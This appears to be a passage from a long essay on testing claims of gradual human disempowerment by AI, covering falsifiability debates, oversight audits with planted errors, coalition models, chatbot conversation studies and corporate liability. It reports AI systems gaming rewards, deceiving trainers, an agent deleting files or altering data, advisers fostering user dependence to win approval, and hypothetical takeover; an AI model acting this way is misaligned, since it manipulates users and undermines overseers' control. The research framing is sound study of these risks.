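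Popper's preference for risky predictions follows from the same calculation. In an online discussion of AI risk, one participant recalled people crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky or his institute with foreseeing how modern AI systems misbehave. The participant disagreed, because researchers had seen similar failures long before. In 1998 a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew this work could have expected later systems to exploit badly designed rewards, whether or not they thought AI would end the world.

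The percentages are judgements, and people will disagree about them. It still helps to ask a believer and a sceptic for their figures before collecting data. If both assign the observation the same probability, the data will not help settle their disagreement.

### What carries over from the Mechanize essay

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call a different claim about AI unfalsifiable. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will develop preferences very unlike ours, and that once these systems are more powerful than people they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. That claim is about misalignment, whereas a structural harm could occur even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

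Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that would precede a hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They concede that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of the superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the friendliness of chatbots as weak evidence, because companies trained the chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since they might be poisoned. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave well, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with it.

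All three run Mechanize, a company that Drago's *Technocalvinism* describes as dedicated to "the full automation of the economy". Automation of that kind starts gradual disempowerment, so they have a commercial interest in people dismissing warnings about it. This is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it does not make those claims wrong.

Mechanize has also published an essay, "The future of AI is already written", which Drago criticises as technological determinism. The essay compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, and argues that attempts to steer development can only delay the inevitable. This view is much closer to what Popper attacked than Kulveit and colleagues' conditional argument is. If a country restricted automation for 50 years, a supporter could still call that a delay.

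Several of the essay's points apply to structural risk:

- **Predictions about earlier stages.** This demand is stronger against gradual disempowerment than against a sudden takeover, because a gradual process has to pass through stages that people can observe.
- **Explaining only afterwards.** A believer who accounts for each new law or employment report once it has appeared, and never before, is open to the same criticism as Yudkowsky and Soares.
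- **Time to notice problems.** Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to spend a long time between powerlessness and dominance. They compare this position to Microsoft's, since nobody could easily shut Microsoft down but it could not take over the world. People could use that period to find and correct faults.

The point about time applies only partly here. Believers in structural risk can agree that people will notice the problem but argue that this won't be enough if each company would lose business by acting alone. Barnett and colleagues support their optimism by citing how developers fixed successive language models, but a developer can fix its own product without its rivals' agreement. Car safety is a better comparison, and it improved partly because governments made rules for every manufacturer.

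Other parts of the essay do not bear on structural risk. Barnett and colleagues argue that training shapes an AI system much more precisely than evolution shaped humans, so developers mostly get the behaviour they train for. But a company could get that behaviour and use it to replace its workforce. For the same reason, millions of polite conversations with chatbots do not count against gradual disempowerment. Barnett and colleagues also consider risks with direct precedents in existing AI systems the most plausible. Structural claims usually rely on precedents from outside AI, such as competition that weakened safety or governments that relied on oil revenue, and critics can examine how well these fit.

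### Arguments that come before the data

A reader replied to the essay that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. On this view, if a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry about future systems even if current models could not do it, so pointing to a lack of empirical evidence does not answer the argument.

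The reply is right that concern does not have to wait for data. Engineers reject a bridge design because of calculations, before anyone builds the bridge, but those calculations use measured strengths of steel and concrete. The argument for gradual disempowerment also has empirical premises, for example that governments neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. If the argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as credible as all its premises taken together, but someone still has to find out how credible the premises are.

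S.K. offers another defence of Yudkowsky and Soares in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line response on the forum LessWrong. S.K. argues that no current model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying. Good behaviour today is therefore about equally likely whether or not the theory is true, and should hardly change anyone's confidence in it.

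This is a fair defence, but it limits what S.K. can use as support. S.K. also cites strange behaviour in current models, such as GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, as evidence of alien drives. The two positions are compatible if the theory predicts odd habits now and rebellion only later. But the odd habits count as a successful prediction only if someone specified them before they appeared.

S.K. also argues that if a superintelligence had a 20 per cent chance of committing genocide and an 80 per cent chance of creating a utopia, building it would still be a bad idea until the danger was negligible. How much evidence people need before acting therefore depends on what they stand to lose and what a precaution costs. A 3 per cent credence in a permanent loss of influence could justify keeping paper ballots, which are cheap, while a 43 per cent credence might not justify an expensive ban that most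 countries would ignore.

### Testing the steps when nobody can wait for the end

Nobody can test a claim about a final catastrophe by waiting for it to happen. Extinction would leave no one to learn from the result, and people who had permanently lost their influence could not act on what they learned. Permanence is also hard to observe, because a society that has not recovered after 20 years might recover after 40.

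*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, proposes studying the intermediate transitions instead. It separates mechanisms that researchers have observed, plausible extrapolations from them, and existential outcomes, which require the most additional assumptions. In place of a single probability of extinction, it suggests estimating narrower ones:

- the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time;
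- the chance that they stop it, once they have detected it in time;
- the chance that they preserve or restore essential functions after a specified disruption.

Researchers would have to define the tasks, the way an organisation uses the AI, the period of observation and what counts as success. Detection is timely only if an effective response is still possible. False alarms matter too, because a monitor that is always sounding the alarm would catch every danger but be useless.

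The proposal is about AI risk in general, but the third probability suits gradual disempowerment well. Suppose several government offices have used AI to decide benefit claims for one to ten years, and researchers ask each to work without it for a month. Someone who expects dependence on AI to become hard to reverse should predict that the offices that have used it longest will recover most slowly, even after allowing for size and workload. A sceptic might expect recovery times to be about the same, because offices can rehire staff and consult written rules.

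Such an exercise cannot establish the final step. The paper warns that recovery from a local incident does not show how a civilisation would recover, and that results from current systems may not apply to more capable ones. Someone who believes the claim could be wrong about benefit offices and still be right about a world with far better AI, but would then need new evidence that reliance becomes irreversible.

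### Does cooperation get easier as everyone's AI gets smarter?

One testable question comes from the dispute over whether obedient AI representatives would protect people. A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper said their own view depended most on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. The co-author, who was unsure of the answer, imagined several governments in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first. Governments with weaker diplomats might also reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out later.

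If Greenblatt is right that good representatives could protect people's interests, better representatives should reach more agreements and keep them. The argument for disempowerment holds only if cooperation keeps failing even when everyone has excellent advice. Researchers could test these predictions by giving the same AI to every party in a simulated arms race, repeating the exercise with more capable models, and recording how many agreements the parties reach, how many they keep and how the weakest party fares.

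More capable AI probably both helps and hurts inspection, because it could detect cheating that human inspectors would miss but could also help a government cheat undetected. Researchers could therefore study inspection on its own by having one AI try to hide a forbidden training run while another looks for it. If inspectors improved faster than cheats, believers in structural risk would lose one of their main reasons for expecting treaties to fail.

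Simulated governments have no voters, and nobody dies if a simulated treaty collapses, so any one experiment should change opinion only slightly. Suppose the chance of seeing no improvement in cooperation is 60 per cent if the disempowerment claim is true and 40 per cent if it is false. Someone who was 20 per cent confident in the claim would become about 27 per cent confident if cooperation failed to improve, and about 14 per cent confident if it improved. Repeating the same game would add little if every version left out the same feature of real politics.

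### Shell games and flinches

In a 2025 post about "shell games and flinches", Kulveit offers a different explanation for why informed people reject gradual disempowerment, describing how they avoid the core argument. In a shell game, the listener moves the hard part of the problem from one system to another. Asked why the economy would keep serving people who no longer work, the listener says that the state will redistribute income. Asked why the state would do so, the listener appeals to some other system. In a flinch, a person follows the argument almost to its conclusion and then turns to an easier subject.

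The shell game is a criticism of reasoning, and anyone can check it without knowing a critic's motives. For example, a critic might say that taxes will protect people's incomes, voters will protect the taxes, independent media will protect the voters, and people's incomes will pay for the media. This is circular, because each defence depends on another.

A circle of defences can still hold, as three poles leaning against one another can stand up, but the defences are not independent. If three independent defences each have a 20 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 per cent. If the loss of people's economic value would bring down all three together, the chance could be as high as 20 per cent. Kulveit's criticism is a good reason to ask what else would have to fail, but it does not show that everything would fail at once.

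The flinch is a claim about psychology, and it resembles the arguments that worried Popper in 1919. Marxists said that unbelievers refused to see the truth because it was against their class interest, and Freudians blamed repression. Both could then count disagreement as confirmation. If believers in gradual disempowerment treated every objection as a flinch, they would be shielding their claim from criticism in the same way.

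Kulveit did better than that, at least with Davidson, whose objections he answered on their merits. Davidson is also a counterexample to the general theory that doubters are avoiding the argument, since he worked out the best case he could for it and still doubted it.

Ordinary disagreement is a rival explanation. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. On existential risk and on jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over causes and forecasts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current state of the technology and that human extinction was unacceptable, but disagreed about how quickly AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray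 Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the gains would concentrate and whether the labour market would correct itself without government action. They also differed over values, including whether the benefits of the transition were worth the loss of stability.

Koçak and colleagues analysed what speakers said and made no claims about their motives, so the study does not rule out flinching. A podcast guest may give a respectable reason for a view held on other grounds. But the study also found that 76 per cent of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker had left unstated. A critic who says "the state will redistribute" may be assuming, perhaps with good reason, that elections will still work. A listener who thinks keeping elections working is the hard part could easily take the omission for a flinch.

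Opponents can use the same kind of explanation against each other. Drago's article opens by quoting Albert Camus as saying that people who lack courage will always find a philosophy to justify their lack of it. This may be true of some people who call automation inevitable, but it isn't evidence that anyone could prevent automation.

Kulveit's diagnosis could be turned into a testable prediction. Researchers could ask informed critics to write out every step of their reply, including what protects each system if the others weaken. If avoidance explains the disagreement, many critics should leave the same steps blank or change their minds when they try to fill them in. Critics whose income depends on AI companies should do so more often than equally informed critics elsewhere. If most critics complete the steps and still disagree, that would count against the diagnosis, and their objections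 would need answers.

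## Choosing measurements that track loss of influence

Someone who has said in advance what would count against a claim still has to measure that evidence. AI use is the easiest thing to count because surveys and company records already cover it. But usage figures, like employment records, do not show whether a worker corrects the AI or approves everything it produces.

### Why adoption figures mislead

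*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, argues that many proposed measures of gradual disempowerment do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. For example, if all programmers have AI write all their code, they have not necessarily lost any influence that matters, and many people would be glad to have so much valuable work done for them.

The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* has the same difficulty. It gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society because of a concern that societies might come to run efficiently "but no longer for human ends". But AI's influence and people's influence can grow together. If a small charity uses AI to translate its leaflets and reaches thousands of families it could not reach before, an indicator of AI's role in the charity's work would rise even though the charity's own influence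 had grown.

Adoption figures are more useful for ruling out a claim of gradual disempowerment than for supporting one. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to take over people's work, so if adoption stalled for ten years in some industry, there would be little reason to think people there were losing influence to AI. High adoption is weak evidence that they are losing influence, because it is about equally likely whether or not they are.

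Records of how people treat an AI's recommendations measure loss of influence more directly. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI has authority over one task or many. He cares more about trends than about any single reading, because each decision to delegate may be reasonable while thousands of them together leave no human deciding anything.

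The override rate is the easiest of these measurements to collect, but also the easiest to misread. If an office overrides 8 per cent of an AI's decisions one year and 2 per cent the next, the staff may be checking less, or the AI may be making fewer mistakes. Some of the earlier overrides may also have been errors. Himmelreich argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and therefore follow AI advice least when it would help them most. He recommends that decision makers who know this about themselves commit in advance to defer to the AI.

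An office that took his advice would have an override rate of zero by design. Whether it had lost influence would depend on what happened afterwards. Odysseus set the terms of his own restraint, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens. An office that reviews its commitment every year, and has sometimes withdrawn it, is in a similar position, unlike one whose staff no longer know how to decide without the AI.

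### Planting errors

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests several measures beyond adoption figures. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a particular job, ask them whether they feel disempowered, or test whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has power over the work, whereas one who prompts an image generator mostly chooses among its outputs. One commenter compared a piano with software that lets a composer specify sound waves directly. The software can produce any sound, but the piano helps a composer more, so the number of things a tool can do is a poor measure of the power it gives its user.

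The most practical suggestion is to test the overseers by sending them decisions they ought to flag and counting how many they let through. Suppose an office reviews 1,000 AI decisions a month and overrides ten. Auditors add 40 faulty decisions, with a safeguard so that none takes effect. If the staff catch 36, the low override rate probably reflects a reliable AI. If they catch six, they are approving decisions without checking them.

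A commenter who has studied failures of oversight thought the test a good idea but saw two limits. Auditors tend to plant mistakes that they expect and can easily construct, so the test will miss unfamiliar ones. It also leaves out the incentives that make oversight fail even when overseers could succeed. An organisation may avoid acting on a fault because it fears legal liability, or may act too slowly to help. Auditors can partly address this by checking whether each planted error is corrected in time. If the staff catch 36 of the 40 but managers correct only nine before payments would have gone out, the office's score should be 22.5 per cent rather than 90.

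A good score also goes out of date. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that better AI can weaken oversight, because reviewers who do less of the work themselves lose the first-hand knowledge they need to spot mistakes. It cites GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65 per cent, GPT-4 scored 39 per cent in late 2023, and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94 per cent. These scores do not measure oversight, since answering questions is a different skill from checking answers, but they show why auditors need a comparison group of specialists working without AI. If both groups miss a planted error, the error was hard, but if only the reviewers miss it, reliance on the AI is a more likely cause.

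When AI agents do the work, auditors would need to plant errors in the intermediate steps as well as in the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a guide that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, points out that a user who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to pursue that goal. If the agent's actions drift from the goal, it may alter data, delete files or waste resources, and a small mistake can spread through many systems. A reviewer who sees only the finished analysis may be unable to tell that the agent dropped some of the measurements. Auditors are more likely to choose realistic errors if somebody has first watched people work with agents, as Passi and Singh did.

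### Deference when there is no right answer

Planted errors only work where auditors know the right answer. Many influential decisions have none, such as which data an analyst should trust or how cautious a forecast should be. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured deference in such cases in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They asked 50 specialists in causal inference (estimating what effect something had) to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. For each of four analytical choices and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists did not know that anyone had assigned the agent a preference.

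The specialists agreed with the agent on the four analytical choices 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller estimated effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The agent seems to have affected the conclusion mainly through the choices that led up to it.

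The specialists mostly remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. But 77 per cent justified their choices with the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent at all. This makes interviews and self-reports less reliable, at least when used alone, because someone who has adopted an AI's reasoning may sincerely report having decided independently.

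The result needs a baseline before it can support a claim about AI. Experts also defer to persuasive colleagues, so a fair comparison would give the same preferences to a human assistant who argues equally well. If the experts followed the human 80 per cent of the time, AI would add only 6 percentage points of deference. Even then, AI could matter more at scale, because one model used in a thousand offices might shift all their decisions in the same direction, while a thousand human assistants would shift them in different directions.

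### Counting who can win a vote

The tests so far examine individual overseers. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, measure power in a group. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that would stop being decisive if it lost any member.

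Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems. They also describe three ways in which people could lose power:

- Under disenfranchisement, an organisation automates people out of the decision.
- Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members of the group that decides.
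- Under agenda control, the AI has no vote but shapes which options people see.

For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can win a vote. There are ten ways to choose three members out of five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. Now suppose AI systems replace the members one at a time.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI | Size of each |
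|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

With two AI members, the three remaining people can still win any vote if they stick together. With three AI members, the two remaining people cannot pass anything without an AI vote, while the AI members can pass anything without a human vote. The smallest winning coalition has three members throughout, so tracking only its size would miss this change. The number of all-human winning coalitions does fall, and most of the fall happens early, since the first replacement removes six of the ten.

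Disenfranchisement produces the opposite pattern. If the organisation abolishes two seats and leaves three people, any two of them can win. Every minimal coalition is still entirely human, so the composition does not show that two people have lost their say. But the size of a minimal coalition falls from three to two, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three. An investigator therefore needs both kinds of measure.

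Agenda control would leave all these figures unchanged. Suppose five people choose a supplier from a shortlist of three that an AI has drawn from 20 bids. All ten minimal coalitions are human, yet the AI has removed 17 options. Boudreaux describes this route as practically invisible, because people do not know about the options they never see. An auditor could detect it by occasionally showing the committee the full list. If, in ten of 50 trials, the committee chose a bid that the AI had left out, the shortlist would be changing a fifth of the decisions. The auditor would then have to repeat the trials with shortlists drawn up by a human clerk, because those also leave out bids that a committee might have preferred.

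### What the coalition model leaves out

Counting seats does not reveal whose interests an AI member serves. An absent member whose AI proxy votes exactly as instructed has lost no influence, but an AI that votes as its manufacturer would like has transferred the seat to the manufacturer. Both committees would have the same row in the table. The dispute between Greenblatt and Kulveit over AI representatives was partly about whose interests such AIs would serve.

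The seat count also doesn't show whether the AI members vote together. Suppose a committee has three people who vote independently, each as likely to say yes as no, and two AI members that run on the same model and always vote alike. The AI pair loses only when all three people oppose it, which happens one time in eight, so it is on the winning side 87.5 per cent of the time. Each person is on the winning side only 62.5 per cent of the time. If the two AI members voted independently of each other, every member would be on the winning side about 69 per cent of the time. People can form blocs too, so the AI members' voting should be compared with that of the people they replaced.

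It is also hard to decide who counts as a member of a coalition. Few governments will give an AI a formal vote, so on paper the coalitions may stay human for decades. But if an official approves every AI decision without reading it, the AI is making the choice even though the official holds the seat. Planting errors in the AI's decisions and checking whether the official catches them can help an investigator decide whether to count the seat as human or AI.

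Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This alone does not establish that AI has taken over. An absolute monarch would satisfy the condition, and so would five people who had agreed to decide everything unanimously, because only all five together could settle anything. It also matters who or what is in the last coalition and whether anyone could change the rules.

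Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take back control from AI systems. The systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be costly. Researchers can study the last two now. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would include exercises like the month without AI imagined earlier for benefit offices. They also recommend that existing evaluations of AI models measure effects on human decision-making. RAND is developing "agency audits" for that purpose.

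### What 1.5 million conversations can establish

The largest dataset on the subject comes from chatbot users. For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which has three forms. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an assistant could lead them to believe that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure them into a judgement that does not reflect their own values, or draft a public comment that does not express what they think.

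People's real values rarely appear in a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. A small model first discarded barely relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each form of harm.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might badly distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or society. The share was below 1 per cent for software development, the subject of about 40 per cent of the conversations.

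The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting imagined conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice do not tell the chatbot.

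Rates this low are sensitive to mistakes in the ratings. The larger model's ratings on a four-level scale were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. In 1.5 million conversations, 0.076 per cent is about 1,140. If the model had wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. The rates could also be too low, because the first model discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on. The contrast between relationships and software is too large for errors of this size to explain, so it is more reliable than the exact rates.

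To study changes over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Conversations about risky subjects became more frequent, but this cannot explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, and the people giving ratings may also have changed. A better model could also raise the share of troubling conversations by reducing other complaints. If 100 rated conversations include five troubling ones and 50 complaints about basic mistakes, halving the complaints raises the troubling share from 5 per cent to nearly 7 per cent, although there are still five troubling conversations.

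Users gave more thumbs up than average to potentially harmful conversations. Those who had adopted false beliefs also rated their conversations above average, while those who had acted against their values rated theirs well below. Approval is therefore a poor indicator of harm that users have not noticed. Companies also train assistants partly on what people prefer, which could reward disempowering replies. However, in a test of one such training signal on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, the signal neither encouraged nor discouraged those replies much.

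These findings do little to support a claim about institutions. The researchers write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A tax office could hand all its decisions to an AI while every official understood what was happening, and none of the officials' conversations would receive a bad rating. Conversely, thousands of people could send love letters they regret without any government or company becoming less responsive to the public. Software development, where AI has taken over the most work, had one of the lowest rates, which suggests that the two problems do not occur together.

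The definition also differs from the one that matters for institutions. *Who's in Charge?* counts the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. By this definition, sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars are not disempowered if they have satellite navigation, but the lost skill matters to whether their navy could cope if the satellites failed.

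To link ratings of conversations to effects on institutions, researchers would need to know whether officials and managers who defer to AI then make different decisions, and whether those decisions serve the public less well. The rating instructions are public, so a government department could use them to rate its own staff's conversations with AI and compare the ratings with the decisions that followed.

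### Reliance that grows with use

An analysis of single conversations cannot detect a habit that forms over months. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models such a habit mathematically. In the model, an AI adviser can only talk, and the person is always free to ignore it. The model tracks the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. This share grows when the adviser's messages encourage reliance and fades when they stop.

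If the person now follows the advice a share ε of the time, the share after the next exchange is (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose η is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and the person starts with no reliance. They follow the advice 10 per cent of the time after one exchange, 18.5 per cent after two and about 26 per cent after three. The share levels off at two thirds. If the adviser then stops encouraging reliance, the share takes about 14 exchanges to fall by half.

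Oberman's index of disempowerment is the difference between what a person could have achieved without an adviser and what they can expect now, judged by what they wanted at the start. It adds a part for the ways the adviser has already steered the person's life to a part for the outcomes the person can no longer guarantee, then subtracts an amount if the adviser is helpful. The guarantee is what the person can expect in the worst case. For example, if a person can secure something worth 100 by acting alone but follows advice 30 per cent of the time, a hostile adviser could reduce the expected value to 70.

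Whether an adviser gains by building reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. If it earns approval after each exchange, it benefits from cultivating a user's reliance only in later exchanges. In Oberman's example, the adviser's best strategy includes cultivating reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. A company that tested its assistant only in short sessions could therefore approve one that would foster dependence in long ones. A fixed cap on the adviser's influence would limit the loss of guarantees, and regularly resetting its memory could remove the incentive, but neither would restore what the person had already lost.

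These proofs concern a simplified person, and Oberman does not estimate how quickly real people become reliant. The person in the model either obeys the advice or does what they would have done anyway. The model leaves out the user who hears "turn left", guesses that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route. That user is using the AI to think better, and adoption figures do not identify this empowering use. The model also leaves out changes in what the person wants, and it always compares the person with their original self, even though their unaided skills may decline with disuse.

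The model treats dependence on a benevolent adviser as a loss of power, because the person can guarantee less if the adviser changes. Someone who cares only about results may disagree. The two parts of the index and the credit are therefore more informative when reported separately than as one total, since good advice could offset a large loss of independence and leave the total near zero. Researchers could look for the pattern Oberman describes by following the same users for a year, recording how often they take the assistant's advice, and then withdrawing the assistant for a week to see how they manage without it.

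### Readings that should lower concern

For each measure, researchers should decide before collecting data what result would make someone who believes in the risk less worried. The table below lists such results, synthesized from the proposals above. Its last column gives the most likely reason each result could be falsely reassuring.

| Measure | Reading that should lower concern | Why it might mislead |
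|---|---|---|
| Adoption of AI | Use stalls or declines in the sector the claim is about. | A few important decisions may depend on AI even if most work does not. |
| Planted errors | As the AI improves, reviewers still catch as many errors as specialists working without it, and managers correct them in time. | The auditors planted easy or familiar errors. |
| Overrides | The rate rises and falls with the AI's actual error rate. | Staff may override the wrong decisions. |
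| Randomly assigned preferences | Experts side with the AI no more often than with an equally persuasive colleague. | People may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. |
| Decisive coalitions | People can still win votes without AI members, and sometimes do so against AI advice. | An AI may have chosen the options. |
| Ratings of conversations | Rates stay flat or fall among the same users, with the same method of rating. | Users may have stopped confiding in the assistant. |
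| Reliance on advice | It levels off at a low share, and people manage well when the assistant is unavailable. | What people want may have changed to suit the advice. |

How much a good result should lower concern depends on where researchers got it. An excellent score for catching planted errors at a software company is almost irrelevant to the claim that AI is weakening citizens' control over their government. The same score across a country's tax, benefits and immigration offices would be strong evidence against one version of that claim, in which officials have stopped exercising judgement.

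Studying those offices would still leave out citizens, who may never use the AI. The worked example of lost tax revenue predicts that laws and spending will follow most citizens' wishes less closely than before. Researchers could check this by measuring how closely laws match opinion polls before and after a country comes to depend on revenue from AI companies, and in similar countries that do not. If policy followed the polls as closely as before, that should lower concern about citizens losing influence, even if officials deferred to AI in most of their daily work.

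## Keeping developers answerable

An audit can show that officials approve whatever an AI recommends, but not who should answer for it. The officials can blame their workload, their managers can blame the budget, and the company that built the system can blame its competitors. If the cause is structural, each of them seems to have an excuse. Critics of the term "structural risk" worry most about the company, which has the most to gain.

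### Whether "accident" or "structural" excuses more

In a January 2023 post, Krueger objected mainly to the word "accident". Krueger thought that calling a disaster an accident absolved the people who had researched, developed and deployed the technology, even though some of them would almost certainly have known better and the rest should have. Krueger did not think they were excused by good intentions or by failing to predict exactly what would go wrong. Krueger also objected to "misuse", because it suggests a villain and almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

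Shah replied that calling a harm "structural" excuses more than calling it an "accident" does, and gave the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Shah limited the point to harms from deploying a product, and agreed that in other contexts "accident" can imply that no one is to blame.

Krueger said Shah had a good point about who answers for a harm, but still thought "structural" often described reality better. Krueger was concerned with preventing the next harm. Krueger argued that if people hear only that a developer was careless, they will conclude that developers just need to take more care, and will overlook the incentives to take less.

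Other commenters disagreed about whether the word "accident" implies that nobody is to blame. Olivier Coutu wrote that people who work on road safety are abandoning the word because it sounds like a plea not to be blamed. Steven Byrnes answered that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Both observations seem accurate, so the word probably matters less than whether anyone asks who did what.

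The Boeing case supports both Shah and Krueger. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, when Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient rival. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the new aircraft with little extra pilot training. Software that it had barely explained to pilots contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The competitive pressure did not stop US prosecutors from charging Boeing with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay more than 2.5 billion dollars to settle the case.

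In January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX shortly after take-off, and investigators said four key bolts had apparently been missing. Fortune (2024) reported that Boeing's finance chief had since said the company's emphasis on production over quality needed to change. Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer whose sister died in the 2019 crash, wrote that he would have expected Boeing to understand this five years earlier. Blame and a large payment had not removed the incentive to put production first, as Krueger would have predicted. But the finance chief's admission doesn't excuse Boeing, because its managers chose how to balance production against quality, and after 2019 they knew how much harm a bad choice could do.

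Structural language can also direct blame towards companies. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that companies pass responsibility to individual users, for instance by adding a note that a chatbot can make mistakes instead of fixing a design that makes its errors sound convincing. They want remedies such as compensation and product recalls. They also warn that public attention is limited, so stories about individual guilt often crowd out stories about systems. For the same reason, stories about systems could distract from a particular company's guilt.

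### Grades of fault under competitive pressure

The legal scale that a commenter raised under Krueger's post can be used to test both positions. Courts and legislatures word the grades differently, but many use the same outline. Suppose an AI company cuts its safety tests from six weeks to one to release a model before a rival, and the model then causes serious harm.

- **Intent.** The company released the model in order to cause the harm.
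- **Known side effect.** The company wanted the revenue and did not want the harm, but was practically certain that the harm would follow.
- **Recklessness.** Managers knew of a substantial risk and took it without a good enough reason.
- **Negligence.** Managers did not know of the risk, but a reasonable company would have looked for it and found it.
- **Blameless accident.** The company did everything that a reasonable company would have done, and the harm happened anyway.

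The rival's plans could explain the company's conduct at any of the first four grades, so a structural cause does not lower the grade by itself. A lorry driver who speeds to meet a deadline is at fault even if every haulage firm sets such deadlines, and the manager who set the deadline may be at fault too. The law sometimes excuses people who act under duress, but duress usually means a threat of death or injury, not a loss of customers.

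Pressure matters mainly to whether the company had a good enough reason for what it did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that, at least in the United States, a company can be at fault even if it did what everyone else in its industry did. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although few tugboats carried one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, and they treat common practice only as evidence of that. Kierans and colleagues conclude that even voluntary AI standards may carry legal weight, because a court can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

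Suppose the five extra weeks of testing would cost 2 million dollars and cut the chance of a 500-million-dollar harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The tests would prevent 5 million dollars of expected harm, so skipping them would be unreasonable even if every rival did.

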